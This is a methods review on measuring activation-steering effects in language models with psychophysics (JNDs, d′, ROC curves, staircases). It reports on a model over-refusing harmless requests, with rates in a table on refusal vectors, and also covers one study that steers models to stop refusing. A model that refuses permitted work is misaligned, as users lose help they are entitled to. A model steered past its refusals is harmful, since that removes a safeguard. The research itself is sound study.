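The choice of range also matters. The tests ended at the strongest effect found, so they could not show any decline beyond it. Bas and Novak (2025) tested past the typical peak in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including punctuation habits, personality traits and personas such as a pirate and Marie Curie, at strengths from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored the results. Trait expression typically followed an inverted U, rising at low strengths, peaking at low to moderate ones and then falling. Coherence and relevance fell as strength increased. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting ones, kept benefiting from stronger steering.

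The two studies are compatible, because a curve can rise almost linearly to its peak and then fall, and Blas and colleagues measured only the rise. Bas and Novak also found that performance peaked, and quality collapsed, at higher strengths when they built vectors from more examples. If a dial is marked in raw steering strengths, rebuilding the vector from fewer examples could therefore make the top few settings unusable.

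### Potency and efficacy

Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency, which is how small a dose produces half the full effect, from its efficacy, which is how large the full effect is. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, applies this distinction to steering and adds the requirement that the output stay coherent at the dose used. The study compares ordinary chat with agent use, in which a model works through a task over several turns with tools. It measures the response as the share of prompts on which a behaviour appeared, and one aim was to stop the model refusing requests.

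Researchers often summarise such a comparison with a single ratio, the effect of steering in agent use divided by its effect in chat at the same strength. Pinto could calculate this ratio for five combinations of model and behaviour. In all five it was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others, so whether agent use seemed to amplify or weaken the steering depended on the strength tested. For one Qwen model the ratio ranged from 10 down to 0.84, and for a Llama model from 0.07 up to 1.1.

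The fitted midpoints were more informative. The Llama model needed a strength of 5.9 to reach half its effect in agent use, against 4.8 in chat. Gemma 3 12B needed only 62% as much strength in agent use as in chat. The ceilings barely differed between the two contexts, but Pinto doesn't take this as proof of equal efficacy, because when the goal is to remove refusals, the curve levels off at the few that remain, and that level doesn't indicate how many there were to remove.

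A slope measured over a fixed window of strengths has the same weakness as the ratio. Suppose a change in potency moves the midpoint of the S-shaped formality control from 5 to 7. The dial still has 6.0 steps, but they have moved up, so at setting 5 the slope drops from 15 to 6.3 points per unit and the JND rises from 0.64 to 1.5. An experimenter who measured only there would wrongly conclude that the control had become less than half as fine. A change in efficacy alters the number of steps instead. If the ceiling fell so that formality rose by only 30 points in total, the number of steps would halve to 3.1 wherever the midpoint was.

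Fitting an S-curve can also mislead if the data include the collapse. In one of Pinto's combinations, the response in agent use reached 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell back to about zero at 43. Only 23% of outputs were still coherent at 30, and 1% at 43. The curve was fitted mainly to the fall, which put its midpoint at 37 and made agent use appear to need far more steering than chat. But the observed response first reached one half at a lower strength in agent use than in chat. Pinto excluded the case, although it was the largest shift of its kind in the study.

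### Weak wording with a strong effect

Prompts also have response curves, with words or numbers in place of steering strengths. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether induced emotions change a model's decisions. In one task, Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum of money and a gamble. The researchers induced fear with either a prompt, whose intensity they varied with words such as "highly", or a steering vector, whose strength they varied directly.

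Fear makes people more cautious, and both the prompt and the vector made the model more cautious. Even with a prompt for mild fear the model never gambled, so asking for stronger fear could not lower the rate. The researchers also estimated how quickly the model's valuation of money flattened as sums grew. Here too, toning down the prompt did not reliably weaken the effect, while raising the vector's strength produced a gradual shift in one direction. In a related task with possible losses, the fear prompt led the model to reject every bet, so the researchers couldn't estimate its aversion to losses.

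A scale of fear words would have almost no usable steps on this measure, because the effect saturates at or before "mild". The vector gave a smoother curve, but its effects were smaller and less reliable, and a gentle slope with a lot of noise also gives a large JND. The experiment measured choices between gambles, so the tone of the text might still have varied between mild and strong fear after the choices stopped changing. But the result shows that an ordered set of words doesn't guarantee an ordered set of effects, as the adverbs tested by Zhou and colleagues also suggested.

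### Steerability and inputs that respond in reverse

Much of the steering literature reduces the response curve to one number, called *steerability*. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, sets out the calculation. The model gets a multiple-choice question, such as whether it would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. One answer matches the target behaviour, here a preference for immediate rewards, and the other doesn't. Before choosing, the model assigns each possible answer a raw score called a logit, and the difference between the two scores measures its leaning:

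$$m = \text{logit}(y^{+}) - \text{logit}(y^{-})$$

Braun averages this leaning over the test questions at each of seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fits a straight line to the averages. The slope is the steerability score.

Steerability resembles the $m'(x)$ in the JND formula, but it is an average slope over the whole window, while the formula uses the slope at a particular setting. It also leaves out the noise, so a behaviour with twice the slope and three times the noise of another would have higher steerability but worse resolution. And the score measures how far the model's output leans towards one of two fixed answers, which may not predict how formal or warm a full paragraph sounds.

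An average slope can hide inputs that respond in the wrong direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of questions with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering shifted the model's leaning in the intended direction on average, but in the opposite direction for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Random sampling of words can't explain these reversals, because the researchers compared the logits directly.

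Reversals limit how accurate a judge can be in a forced-choice test. Suppose a formality control makes emails more formal on two thirds of requests and less formal by the same amount on the rest. The judge will pick the email from the higher setting at most 67% of the time, however far apart the settings are, so accuracy never reaches the 75% needed for a pooled JND. If the reversed changes are so small that the judge can only guess on those requests, the limit is 83%, and a pooled JND exists but is larger than it would be without the reversals. The limit therefore depends on how large the reversals are as well as how common they are.

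### Predicting steerability from activations

Predicting from activations which traits respond well would save a lot of testing. Building a vector already requires activations from texts with the trait and texts without it. Braun and colleagues measured the distance between these two groups along the steering direction, in units of their standard deviation. This is d′ again, applied to activations instead of judged outputs. Behaviours with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

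Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found much the same in six newer models, with 38 sets of questions. Their measure divides the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \boldsymbol{\mu} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{+}) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma^{-})}$$

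Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the difference between the group averages, and each $\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)$ is one group's variance summed over all dimensions. The correlation with steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models.

Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found no relationship between the separation of positive and negative examples and the trait scores that steering achieved (correlation −0.045). They concluded that separation can't help anyone choose a steering strength in advance.

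The difference probably comes from what each team measured. Bas and Novak describe separation in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores, but they don't divide either difference by the spread within each group. Suppose one behaviour has a gap of 10 and a standard deviation of 10, and another has a gap of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. The first has the larger raw gap, but the second is four times better separated by d′, which divides the gap by the standard deviation, and its two groups hardly overlap.

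The studies also measured different outcomes. The two that found a relationship used multiple-choice questions and measured how far steering shifted the answers. Bas and Novak used the average trait score of open-ended text, which can be high without any response to steering if the model shows the trait anyway. Part of the positive result may also come from how Bhattarai and Alhanai's measure is defined. Its numerator includes the vector's length, and if the vector keeps its natural length, a longer one gives a bigger push per unit of strength. None of the three studies compared both kinds of separation on the same behaviours and outcomes, so the reason for the disagreement remains uncertain.

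A direction that separates two kinds of prompt well doesn't necessarily control the model's behavior. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3 4B that distinguishes paper gains and losses from realized ones, a difference that affects how much risk people take next. The direction they found separated the two kinds of prompt, including new ones, but steering along it hardly changed the model's bets. On 648 prompts, the median change was zero at all five strengths tested, and steering in the opposite direction raised the average bet slightly instead of lowering it. The response curve for betting was essentially flat, so it has no JND.

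### Which curves allow a threshold

A JND describes a control only over settings where turning it up gives more of the trait. Beyond a peak, readers in a forced-choice test will more often pick the text from the lower setting. In the ratings that Diallo and colleagues collected, joy fell from 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 to 3.83 at 0.35. By the same rough calculation as before, the text from the higher setting would seem more joyful only 41% of the time. An experimenter who pooled pairs from both sides of the peak would mix accuracies above and below 50%, and might wrongly conclude that the control does nothing. Experimenters need to find the rising part of the range before they measure the threshold, and that part should end where readers start to have trouble with the text.

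The curve also needs to be smooth over the distance being tested. If formality jumps between settings 3 and 4 and is flat elsewhere, a judge will easily tell 3 from 4 but will have to guess when comparing 4 with 9. The result then depends on which pairs the experimenter chose.

Finally, the curve has to be similar from one prompt to the next, which a smooth average doesn't show. Suppose ten requests each switch abruptly from casual to formal at a different point on the dial, and their average rises by 6 points per unit, like the original straight-line control. For any one request, the user still has only two levels to choose from, as with the earlier control that wrote only casual or formal emails. The near-linear curves of Blas and colleagues are averages over many scenarios and could in principle hide such jumps. A separate curve for each prompt, with several outputs at every setting, would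 reveal them.

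## Separating sensitivity from response bias

Many experiments on trait control measure rates instead of using forced choice. They show a judge one email at a time and count how many the judge calls formal, or they count how often a model refuses or hedges. Such a rate depends both on how well the judge can tell the emails apart and on how willing the judge is to say "formal". Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each.

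### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

In the straight-line formality control, emails average 50 points of judged formality at setting 5 and 62 at setting 7, with a total standard deviation of 10. A judge reads a batch of emails from setting 5 to learn what they are like. The judge then sees new emails one at a time, half from each setting, and says whether each is "more formal" than the batch. A *hit* is a "more formal" response to an email from setting 7, and a *false alarm* is the same response to an email from setting 5.

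The score an email must reach before the judge says "more formal" is the *criterion*. The hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $FA$ together give both the sensitivity and the position of the criterion:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(FA)\right]$$

The function $z$ is the inverse of $\Phi$ and turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.88)$ is about 1.2. The measure $c$ is the distance of the criterion from the midpoint between the two distributions. A positive $c$ means the judge is biased against saying "more formal".

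| Judge | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 12% | 69% | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Ready | 88% | 50% | 69% | 1.2 | −0.6 |
| Noiseless | 60% | 11% | 75% | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The cautious and ready judges are equally good at telling the emails apart, but the ready judge detects far more of the emails from setting 7. The ready judge also has a much higher detection rate than the noiseless judge, even though the noiseless judge is the most sensitive of the three.

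A threshold based on hits alone has the same fault. If the threshold is the increase in setting that a judge detects 75% of the time, it is 1.1 units for the ready judge and 3.1 for the cautious one. In a forced choice, both judges have a JND of 1.6 units.

If a judge gives no false alarms, $z(FA)$ is infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a response to each count and one to the number of trials. With few trials, this correction limits how large d′ can be.

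### ROC curves and unequal variance

If the judge's criterion moves while the emails stay the same, hits and false alarms rise or fall together. A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every criterion. If the judge scores the emails, the experimenter can easily draw the curve by counting every score above 40 as "more formal", then every score above 45, and so on. Each cut-off gives one point.

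d′ is the same at every point on the curve when both settings have the same spread, but it depends on the judge's criterion when the spreads differ. In the control whose noise grows with the trait, emails from setting 5 average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and emails from setting 7 average 62 with a standard deviation of 12.4. A judge with a criterion of 50 gets a d′ of 0.97, while a judge with a criterion of 70 gets 1.35 from the same scores.

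Plotting $z(H)$ against $z(FA)$ shows whether the two settings have equal spreads. Two bell curves give a straight line whose slope is the lower setting's standard deviation divided by the higher setting's. Equal spreads give a slope of 1, but here the slope is 0.81. The area under the ordinary ROC curve works even when the spreads differ, because it doesn't depend on where any one judge puts the criterion. The area here is 0.77, which is also the accuracy a judge would reach in a forced choice.

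### Models that decide whether to act

Researchers have applied these measures to language models as observers, mostly in tasks where the model must decide whether to do something. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) begins by comparing two models on a test of when to call an external tool. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini have almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely calls the tool, even when it should, while Phi calls it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't.

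To compare criteria across models, Dong and colleagues built a test called FLIPACT, in which a rule computes how strong the evidence for acting is. A typical question says that a room is very dry and asks whether using a humidifier would be wise. The state of the room is a number $v$, with 0 as normal, and the tool changes it by $\delta\mu$, where $\delta$ is the direction and $\mu$ the size of the effect. The evidence score is how much closer to normal the tool brings the room:

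$$\Delta U = |v| - |v + \delta\mu|$$

The humidifier scores +2 in a very dry room and −2 in a dangerously wet one. The right answer is Yes whenever the score is above zero. Because the same tool appears in both rooms, a model can't succeed just by knowing what a humidifier does. For each of 44 open models, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to the answers:

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\Delta U - \tau)}}$$

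The slope $a$ stands for sensitivity, and $\tau$, the score at which the curve crosses one half, stands for the criterion. Sensitivity mostly rose with size within a model family, and it correlated with d′ on three of four outside benchmarks. Of the 21 models with reasoning switched off and a well-determined criterion, 18 had a conservative criterion, meaning they said Yes less often than the rule warranted. Size alone doesn't set the criterion, since two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

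Some of this caution was a preference for the word "No". When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, four of 16 models still mostly answered "No", although "No" now meant "go ahead". An experimenter could run the same check on a judge of formality by asking in half the trials whether an email is more formal, and in the other half whether it is less formal.

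The researchers then tried to move the criterion by steering. They found a direction in each model's activations that predicted its Yes and No answers, and added it while the model took the tool-calling test. The criterion moved towards acting in all five models in the main experiment. The more cautious Mistral model called the tool on 55% of examples instead of 37%, and its $c$ fell from 0.39 to −0.13. Its accuracy fell by three points because the extra calls included many false alarms.

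In a second experiment, the researchers trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves. On questions held out of the training, the criterion moved towards acting in all four, though in one the shift fell just short of significance. No model's sensitivity changed significantly, but for two models the data could not rule out a meaningful change. In both experiments the researchers picked steering strengths that roughly preserved sensitivity, and for one further model they found no such strength. Steering can therefore move the criterion alone, but not at every strength.

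After the imitation training, the d′ of Qwen3 8B rose by 0.72 on a test of whether a problem contains enough information to solve it, but the area under its ROC curve fell by 0.012. Without the ROC curve, the result would have looked like a gain in sensitivity. The model's $z$ plot had a slope of 1.42, so the d′ given by the equal-variance formula depended on the criterion, which had moved to a part of the curve where the formula gives a larger d′.

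### A fitted slope without graded responses

In FLIPACT, the chance of a Yes didn't rise steadily with the evidence, so the fitted slopes may not measure how finely a model responds to evidence. Qwen3 32B's slope of 0.58, for example, implies a smooth rise from 50% to 75% over 1.9 points of evidence.

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Yes-rate, 21 models | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

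The models' answers depended on the sign of the evidence but not on its size. The Yes-rate jumped between scores of −1 and 0 and was nearly flat on either side, and a step function predicted new answers about as well as the logistic curve. In nine of the 21 models, the Yes-rate never reached one half at any score, so no observed Yes-rate confirms their criterion, which is the point where the fitted curve crosses one half. Dong and colleagues therefore interpret only the sign and rank order of $\tau$.

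The models may be unable to distinguish degrees of evidence, or they may just not do so when asked whether an action is wise. In either case, the slope shows which models can tell helpful actions from harmful ones, but it can't be converted into a JND. An experimenter who fits a curve to judgments of formality needs to check that accuracy rises across the intermediate gaps.

### Temperature and stated base rates

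Psychologists can move a person's criterion without changing the stimuli, by changing the rewards for hits and the penalties for false alarms. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, has the same effect. Three models answered factual questions at seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials. Correct answers counted as the signal, and the evidence was the average log-probability the model gave to the words of its answer.

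Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.07 to 0.15, and the criterion also shifted. The models hadn't become more knowledgeable; on one question set, the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 8B fell from 59% to 34%. Temperature changes which answers the model gives, so the observer judges different material at each setting. A formality control also changes the text, so an experimenter can't assume that turning it up leaves sensitivity unchanged.

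The slope of the $z$ plot was below 1 in all 42 conditions, which makes a d′ from a single pair of rates unreliable. Fitted sensitivities can also be misleading. At the lowest temperature, Mistral's fitted sensitivity was 1.86, but its ROC area was only 0.62, which would correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.43 if both distributions were bell curves. Cacioli warns that the Mistral fits are based on sparse data, so the areas are safer to compare.

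*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a cleaner shift in criterion when it tested whether models can recognise AI-written text. Six base models and their post-trained versions (trained further to act as assistants) judged German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts were AI-written and others 80%. The higher figure moved the criterion towards answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either figure. Across all 72, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average, while d′ moved by 0.14 in no consistent direction. One sentence in a judge's instructions can therefore change its detection rate a great deal while barely affecting its ability to tell texts apart.

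Naming the two answers in the opposite order had a similar effect. One base model answered "AI" for 89% of the chat messages with one order and 0% with the other.

Many models also had a d′ below zero, which means they rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. A bias towards answering "human" can't cause this, because it lowers the evidence for "AI" equally for all texts. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations separated the texts well, so the information needed for a better judgment was available. On average, post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34. If an experimenter used a model with a negative d′ to judge a trait, a working control could appear to move the trait in the wrong direction.

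### Settings that move a model's own criterion

For a trait that is either present or absent, such as refusing a request, the model that writes the text also has a criterion. It refuses when a request seems dangerous enough, and a setting may change only that threshold. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested this in 13 models, counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. The study varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The prompt's main priority, such as answering directly or refusing, affected the criterion much more than d′ (partial eta squared of 0.286 against 0.080). All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusing than under prompts that emphasised answering.

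They also tested prompts at three levels of explicitness. As the prompts became more explicit, the average criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, while the average d′ did not change significantly (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A model with these average values would go from refusing about 75% of unsafe requests to 80%, and from about 5% of safe requests to 6%. The three levels are clearly ordered, but a user would rarely notice the difference in single replies. A judge who saw one reply from each end of the range to the same unsafe request could pick the one from the more explicit prompt only about 52% of the time. The exact rates are uncertain because a second language model classified the replies, and it agreed with a human rater on 69% of a small sample.

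Steering can move refusals in the same way. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), stronger steering raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests across the whole range of strengths. *OPIUM* (2026) reports similar results for a standard refusal vector in Qwen2.5 7B and proposes a method to reduce the side effects. Readers can roughly convert the published rates into d′ and $c$ by counting anything short of full compliance with a harmless request as a false alarm.

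| Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful requests resisted | Harmless requests not fully answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 67.5% | 43.7% | 0.61 | −0.15 |
| Standard refusal vector | 85.9% | 61.6% | 0.78 | −0.69 |
| OPIUM | 72.5% | 38.7% | 0.89 | −0.16 |

The standard vector mainly moved the criterion. Its small gain in d′ could be due to chance, given about 320 requests of each kind. OPIUM barely moved the criterion and may have increased d′, although the evidence for that increase is borderline. Someone who looked only at harmful requests would conclude that the standard vector worked better.

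### Traits that come in degrees

A warmth setting should make nearly every reply somewhat warmer, rather than change which replies are warm. Some traits combine both patterns. A hedging control might change both whether the model qualifies an answer and how many qualifications it adds. Plotting the scores of individual outputs at each setting helps tell the patterns apart, because a criterion shift changes how many outputs fall into each of two clusters, while a graded shift moves the whole distribution.

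An experimenter can use d′ with both kinds of trait because it needs only two distributions. The lower setting can be called "noise" and the higher one "signal" without claiming that the lower setting lacks the trait. Whether the trait is refusal or warmth, d′ then measures how well one can tell the two settings apart from the outputs.

A graded trait has no natural "signal absent" class. In a hearing test, someone who reports a tone when none was played has made a mistake. But an email written at setting 6 still has some formality, and generation noise can make it more formal than an email written at setting 7. In the straight-line control, with a generation noise of 8 points, this happens in 30% of pairs. A judge who picks the setting 6 email as the more formal one in those pairs has read the emails correctly, but the experimenter scores the answer as an error.

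d′ is still valid, but the objection changes how it should be interpreted. Like the JND, d′ describes the control and the judge together, so a low value may come from the control rather than the judge. The objection is more serious for $c$, because its zero point depends on which settings the experimenter compares. A judge might call any email scoring above 60 "formal". Comparing settings 5 and 7 gives a $c$ of +0.4, so the judge seems reluctant to say "formal". Comparing settings 6 and 8 gives −0.2, so the same judge seems inclined to say it, although the sensitivity is 1.2 both times. Dong and colleagues raise the same problem for benchmarks, where $c$ depends on the mix of examples. On three of their four outside benchmarks, a model's FLIPACT criterion was almost unrelated to its $c$.

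Forced choice avoids most response bias because the judge needs no criterion, but a preference for one position still lowers accuracy, even when the order is randomised. If a judge treats the second email as 10 points more formal than it is, and compares emails from settings 5 and 7, it correctly picks the one from setting 7 as more formal 94% of the time when that email comes second and 56% when it comes first. The average is 75%, compared with 80% for an unbiased judge, and the JND rises from 1.6 units to about 2.0.

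Recording the two orders separately recovers the sensitivity. The experimenter counts "the second is more formal" as a hit when the second email came from the higher setting and as a false alarm when it came from the lower one. The sensitivity is then

$$d' = \frac{z(H) - z(FA)}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which gives 1.2 here, the same as for an unbiased judge. The correction only works if the emails still influence the answers. A judge who always picks the second email has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, and these reveal nothing about whether it could tell the emails apart.

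## Finding the threshold with staircases and fixed levels

To measure the JND of a formality control, an experimenter has to decide which differences between settings to test. A judge will order emails from settings 4 and 10 correctly almost every time, and will be guessing with emails from 4 and 4.1. The useful differences lie in between, but the experimenter doesn't know where until testing has begun. They can choose a spread of differences in advance, or let each answer determine the next one.

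### Levels chosen in advance

In the *method of constant stimuli*, the experimenter picks several differences, tests each one many times in random order, and fits a psychometric function to the results. A judge comparing emails from setting 4 of the straight-line formality control with emails from higher settings should score as follows.

| Difference in setting | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
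| Correct answers | 58% | 66% | 80% | 90% | 96% |

A curve through these points crosses 75% at 1.6 units, which is the JND. Levitt (1971) notes in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* that the method covers a wide range of levels, so the experimenter can check whether the assumed curve fits. But many trials fall far from the threshold, and finding the right range often takes a preliminary experiment.

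### Staircases

A *staircase* makes the next comparison harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones. The simplest version reduces the difference after every right answer and increases it by the same amount after every wrong one, so it settles where 50% of answers are right. That works when a listener reports whether they heard a faint tone. In a forced choice, a judge who guesses also gets 50% right, so the difference would drift towards zero. Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* that an experiment on acceleration in real cars used this rule with forced choices. Its thresholds may therefore not show what drivers can reliably notice.

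Levitt's solution is to ask for more evidence before making the task harder. Under the *two-down-one-up* rule, the difference shrinks only after two right answers in a row and grows after any wrong answer. If the chance of a right answer is $p$, the chance of two in a row is $p^2$. The staircase settles where a move down is as likely as a move up:

$$p^2 = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.707$$

Requiring three right answers in a row gives $p^3 = 0.5$, or 79.4%.

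Neither rule settles at the usual 75%. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, gets there by changing the difference after every answer but making the steps unequal. The staircase stays level on average when

$$p \times \text{step down} = (1-p) \times \text{step up}$$

At 75%, the step up must be three times the step down. (The paper's printed equation has the two steps the wrong way round, as Kaernbach later noted on a mailing list.)

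| Rule | Settles at | Difference on the formality control |
|---|---|---|
| One right answer down, one wrong answer up | 50% | 0 |
| Two right answers down, one wrong answer up | 70.7% | 1.3 units |
| Every answer counts, step up three times the step down | 75% | 1.6 units |
| Three right answers down, one wrong answer up | 79.4% | 1.9 units |

In Kaernbach's simulations, the weighted rule needed about 10% fewer trials than two-down-one-up to reach the same precision. The weighted rule uses every answer, whereas the three-down rule responds to two right answers followed by a wrong one exactly as it does to a single wrong answer.

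Step size matters more than the choice of rule. Levitt reports that starting with steps twice the ideal size reduces efficiency by about 25%, while starting with steps half the ideal size removes nearly all of it, because the staircase uses its trials moving slowly towards the threshold. Experimenters usually start with large steps and halve them once the direction has reversed a few times.

The percentages in the table apply to forced choices. With yes-or-no questions, the result also depends on the judge's criterion. In *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation*, Tarasi, Covelli and colleagues (2026) had people look for faint grey circles and aimed for a contrast at which they would be right 70% of the time. An ordinary two-down-one-up staircase, which always showed the circles, gave a contrast at which the 69 people analysed were right 84% of the time in a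 later test. With a staircase that included blank displays and counted false alarms, they were right 71% of the time.

Much of that gap arises because the ordinary staircase counts only the displays that contain a circle. It is designed to find the level at which people detect 71% of the circles, and if they also correctly reject 90% of the blank displays, their overall accuracy is about 80%. The same would happen if people judged whether single emails were "more formal", unless the experimenter mixed in emails from the base setting.

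### Bayesian methods

A Bayesian method uses all of the judge's answers, while a staircase moves according to the last few. The experimenter gives each possible JND a probability, then after each answer multiplies that probability by the chance of getting that answer if that JND were the true one. Suppose JNDs of 1.0, 1.6 and 2.5 units seem equally likely, and the judge gets a comparison at 2 units wrong. The chances of that error are 9%, 20% and 29% respectively. Once rescaled to add up to 100%, the probabilities of the three JNDs become 15%, 34% and 51%.

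Watson and Pelli published the best-known Bayesian staircase, QUEST, in 1983, and *jsQUEST* adapts it for online experiments. King-Smith (1994) explains that such methods run the next trial at the threshold that currently looks most likely. To save trials, Bayesian staircases often assume a slope for the psychometric function and estimate only the threshold. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* warns that this estimate can be biased if the assumed slope is wrong.

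The Psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler introduced in 1999, estimates the threshold and the slope together. Before each trial, it works out how uncertain both would remain after a right answer and after a wrong one, and tests the difference with the lowest expected uncertainty:

$$\Delta_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{\Delta}\left[P(\text{right}\mid\Delta)\,H_{\text{right}} + P(\text{wrong}\mid\Delta)\,H_{\text{wrong}}\right]$$

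$H$ is the entropy of the updated probabilities, a measure of their uncertainty. A very large difference is a poor choice because nearly every candidate curve predicts a right answer, so the answer would hardly change the probabilities. A later version called Psi-marginal, described in Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method*, can also allow for an unknown lapse rate, but it uses trials to estimate the lapse rate only where that improves the estimates of interest.

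These methods need far fewer trials to find a threshold than a slope. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain* reports that, in simulations of another Bayesian method, comparable accuracy took about 30 trials for the threshold and 500 for the slope. Watson's *QUEST+* extends the approach to many other designs, including scales built from paired comparisons.

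### A protocol for a formality control

A staircase for a trait could run as follows.

1. Choose a base setting, such as 4, and a starting difference that should be easy to notice, such as 3.
2. Draw a new request at random from a large pool.
3. Generate one email at setting 4 and one at 4 plus the current difference, both answering that request, with random word choice switched on.
4. Ask the judge which email is more formal, once in each order, starting a new conversation each time.
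5. If the two answers agree, use that answer. If they conflict, pick one at random, and save both.
6. Reduce the difference after two right answers in a row. Increase it after any wrong answer.
7. Stop after a set number of *reversals*, the points where the difference changes direction, and average the later ones.
8. Repeat the procedure at other base settings.

Counting every conflict in step 5 as an error would be simpler, but the staircase would settle at a larger difference because the judge would have to be right in both orders. Near the top of the dial, where there isn't room to add the difference, the experimenter can subtract it from the base setting instead.

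The table traces an invented run on the straight-line control. The steps are 0.5 until the second reversal and 0.25 after that.

| Comparisons | Differences tried | Wrong answers | Reversal at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 9th | 1.0 |
| 10–13 | 1.5, 2.0 | 11th | 2.0 |
| 14–20 | 1.75, 1.5, 1.25, 1.0 | 20th | 1.0 |
| 21–24 | 1.25, 1.5 | 22nd | 1.5 |
| 25–28 | 1.25, 1.0 | 28th | 1.0 |
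| 29–32 | 1.25, 1.5, 1.75 | 29th, 30th | 1.75 |
| 33–36 | 1.5, 1.25 | 36th | 1.25 |
| 37–38 | 1.5 | none | 1.5 |

The last six reversals average 1.33 units, close to the 1.3 where the rule should settle. Multiplying 1.33 by 1.24 gives a 75% threshold of about 1.65, provided the psychometric function has the assumed shape.

The close match is partly luck. Even if all 38 comparisons had used the right difference, the threshold would have a standard error of about half a unit, so another run could easily end at 0.8 or 1.8. Levitt recommends at least six or eight reversals, but Lilljebjörn and colleagues cite later work showing that the starting level strongly biases results from fewer than 20 reversals. At this run's rate, 20 reversals would take about 90 comparisons for each base setting.

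Lilljebjörn and colleagues asked professional test drivers from a truck manufacturer to compare pairs of accelerations in a simulator, with 20 trials for each version of the simulator's motion. For one version, the nine drivers' JNDs ranged from 0.9% to 24%, and the researchers concluded that 20 trials had been too few. They used the staircase only to choose which differences to present, then fitted a psychometric function to the answers. This lets an experimenter run a two-down-one-up staircase and still report a 75% threshold.

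### When the assumptions fail

Only one of the assumptions that Levitt lists is essential to a staircase, namely that accuracy rises with the difference, at least over the range tested. If a trait peaks and then fades as the setting increases, a wrong answer beyond the peak makes the staircase increase the difference, which makes the next answer more likely to be wrong. The staircase can then keep increasing the difference until it reaches the maximum setting.

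*Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed levels with five Bayesian methods in simulations of depth perception, where accuracy can also peak and then fall. Each method used 60 to 120 trials. Assuming that accuracy could only rise gave every method a median bias of over 4,000%, while fitting a curve that allowed for a fall kept it below 5%. For Psi-marginal with 120 trials, allowing for a fall did not make the estimates worse even when accuracy kept rising. An experimenter who doesn't know where accuracy peaks for a trait should therefore allow for a fall, or test a few wide differences first.

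The analysis also usually assumes that trials are independent, which fails if the model always picks the most probable next word. At any given pair of settings, the same request then produces the same two emails every time. If the judge is deterministic too, it might always be right at a difference of 1.5 and always wrong at 1.25. The staircase would keep alternating between those two values, and the perfect agreement between its reversals would look like high precision. Using a new request for each trial brings back some variation, but this only shows how much the control's effect varies between requests and leaves the generation noise unmeasured.

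A human judge's answer can also influence their next one. Levitt suggests testing for this by running two identical staircases at once, using one to choose the trial after each right answer and the other to choose the trial after each wrong answer. If the answers are independent, both staircases should end at the same level. In a hearing experiment where the answers were "yes" or "no" rather than right or wrong, the same check implied a difference of about 1 decibel for one listener. Model judges need this check only if they see earlier comparisons in the same conversation.

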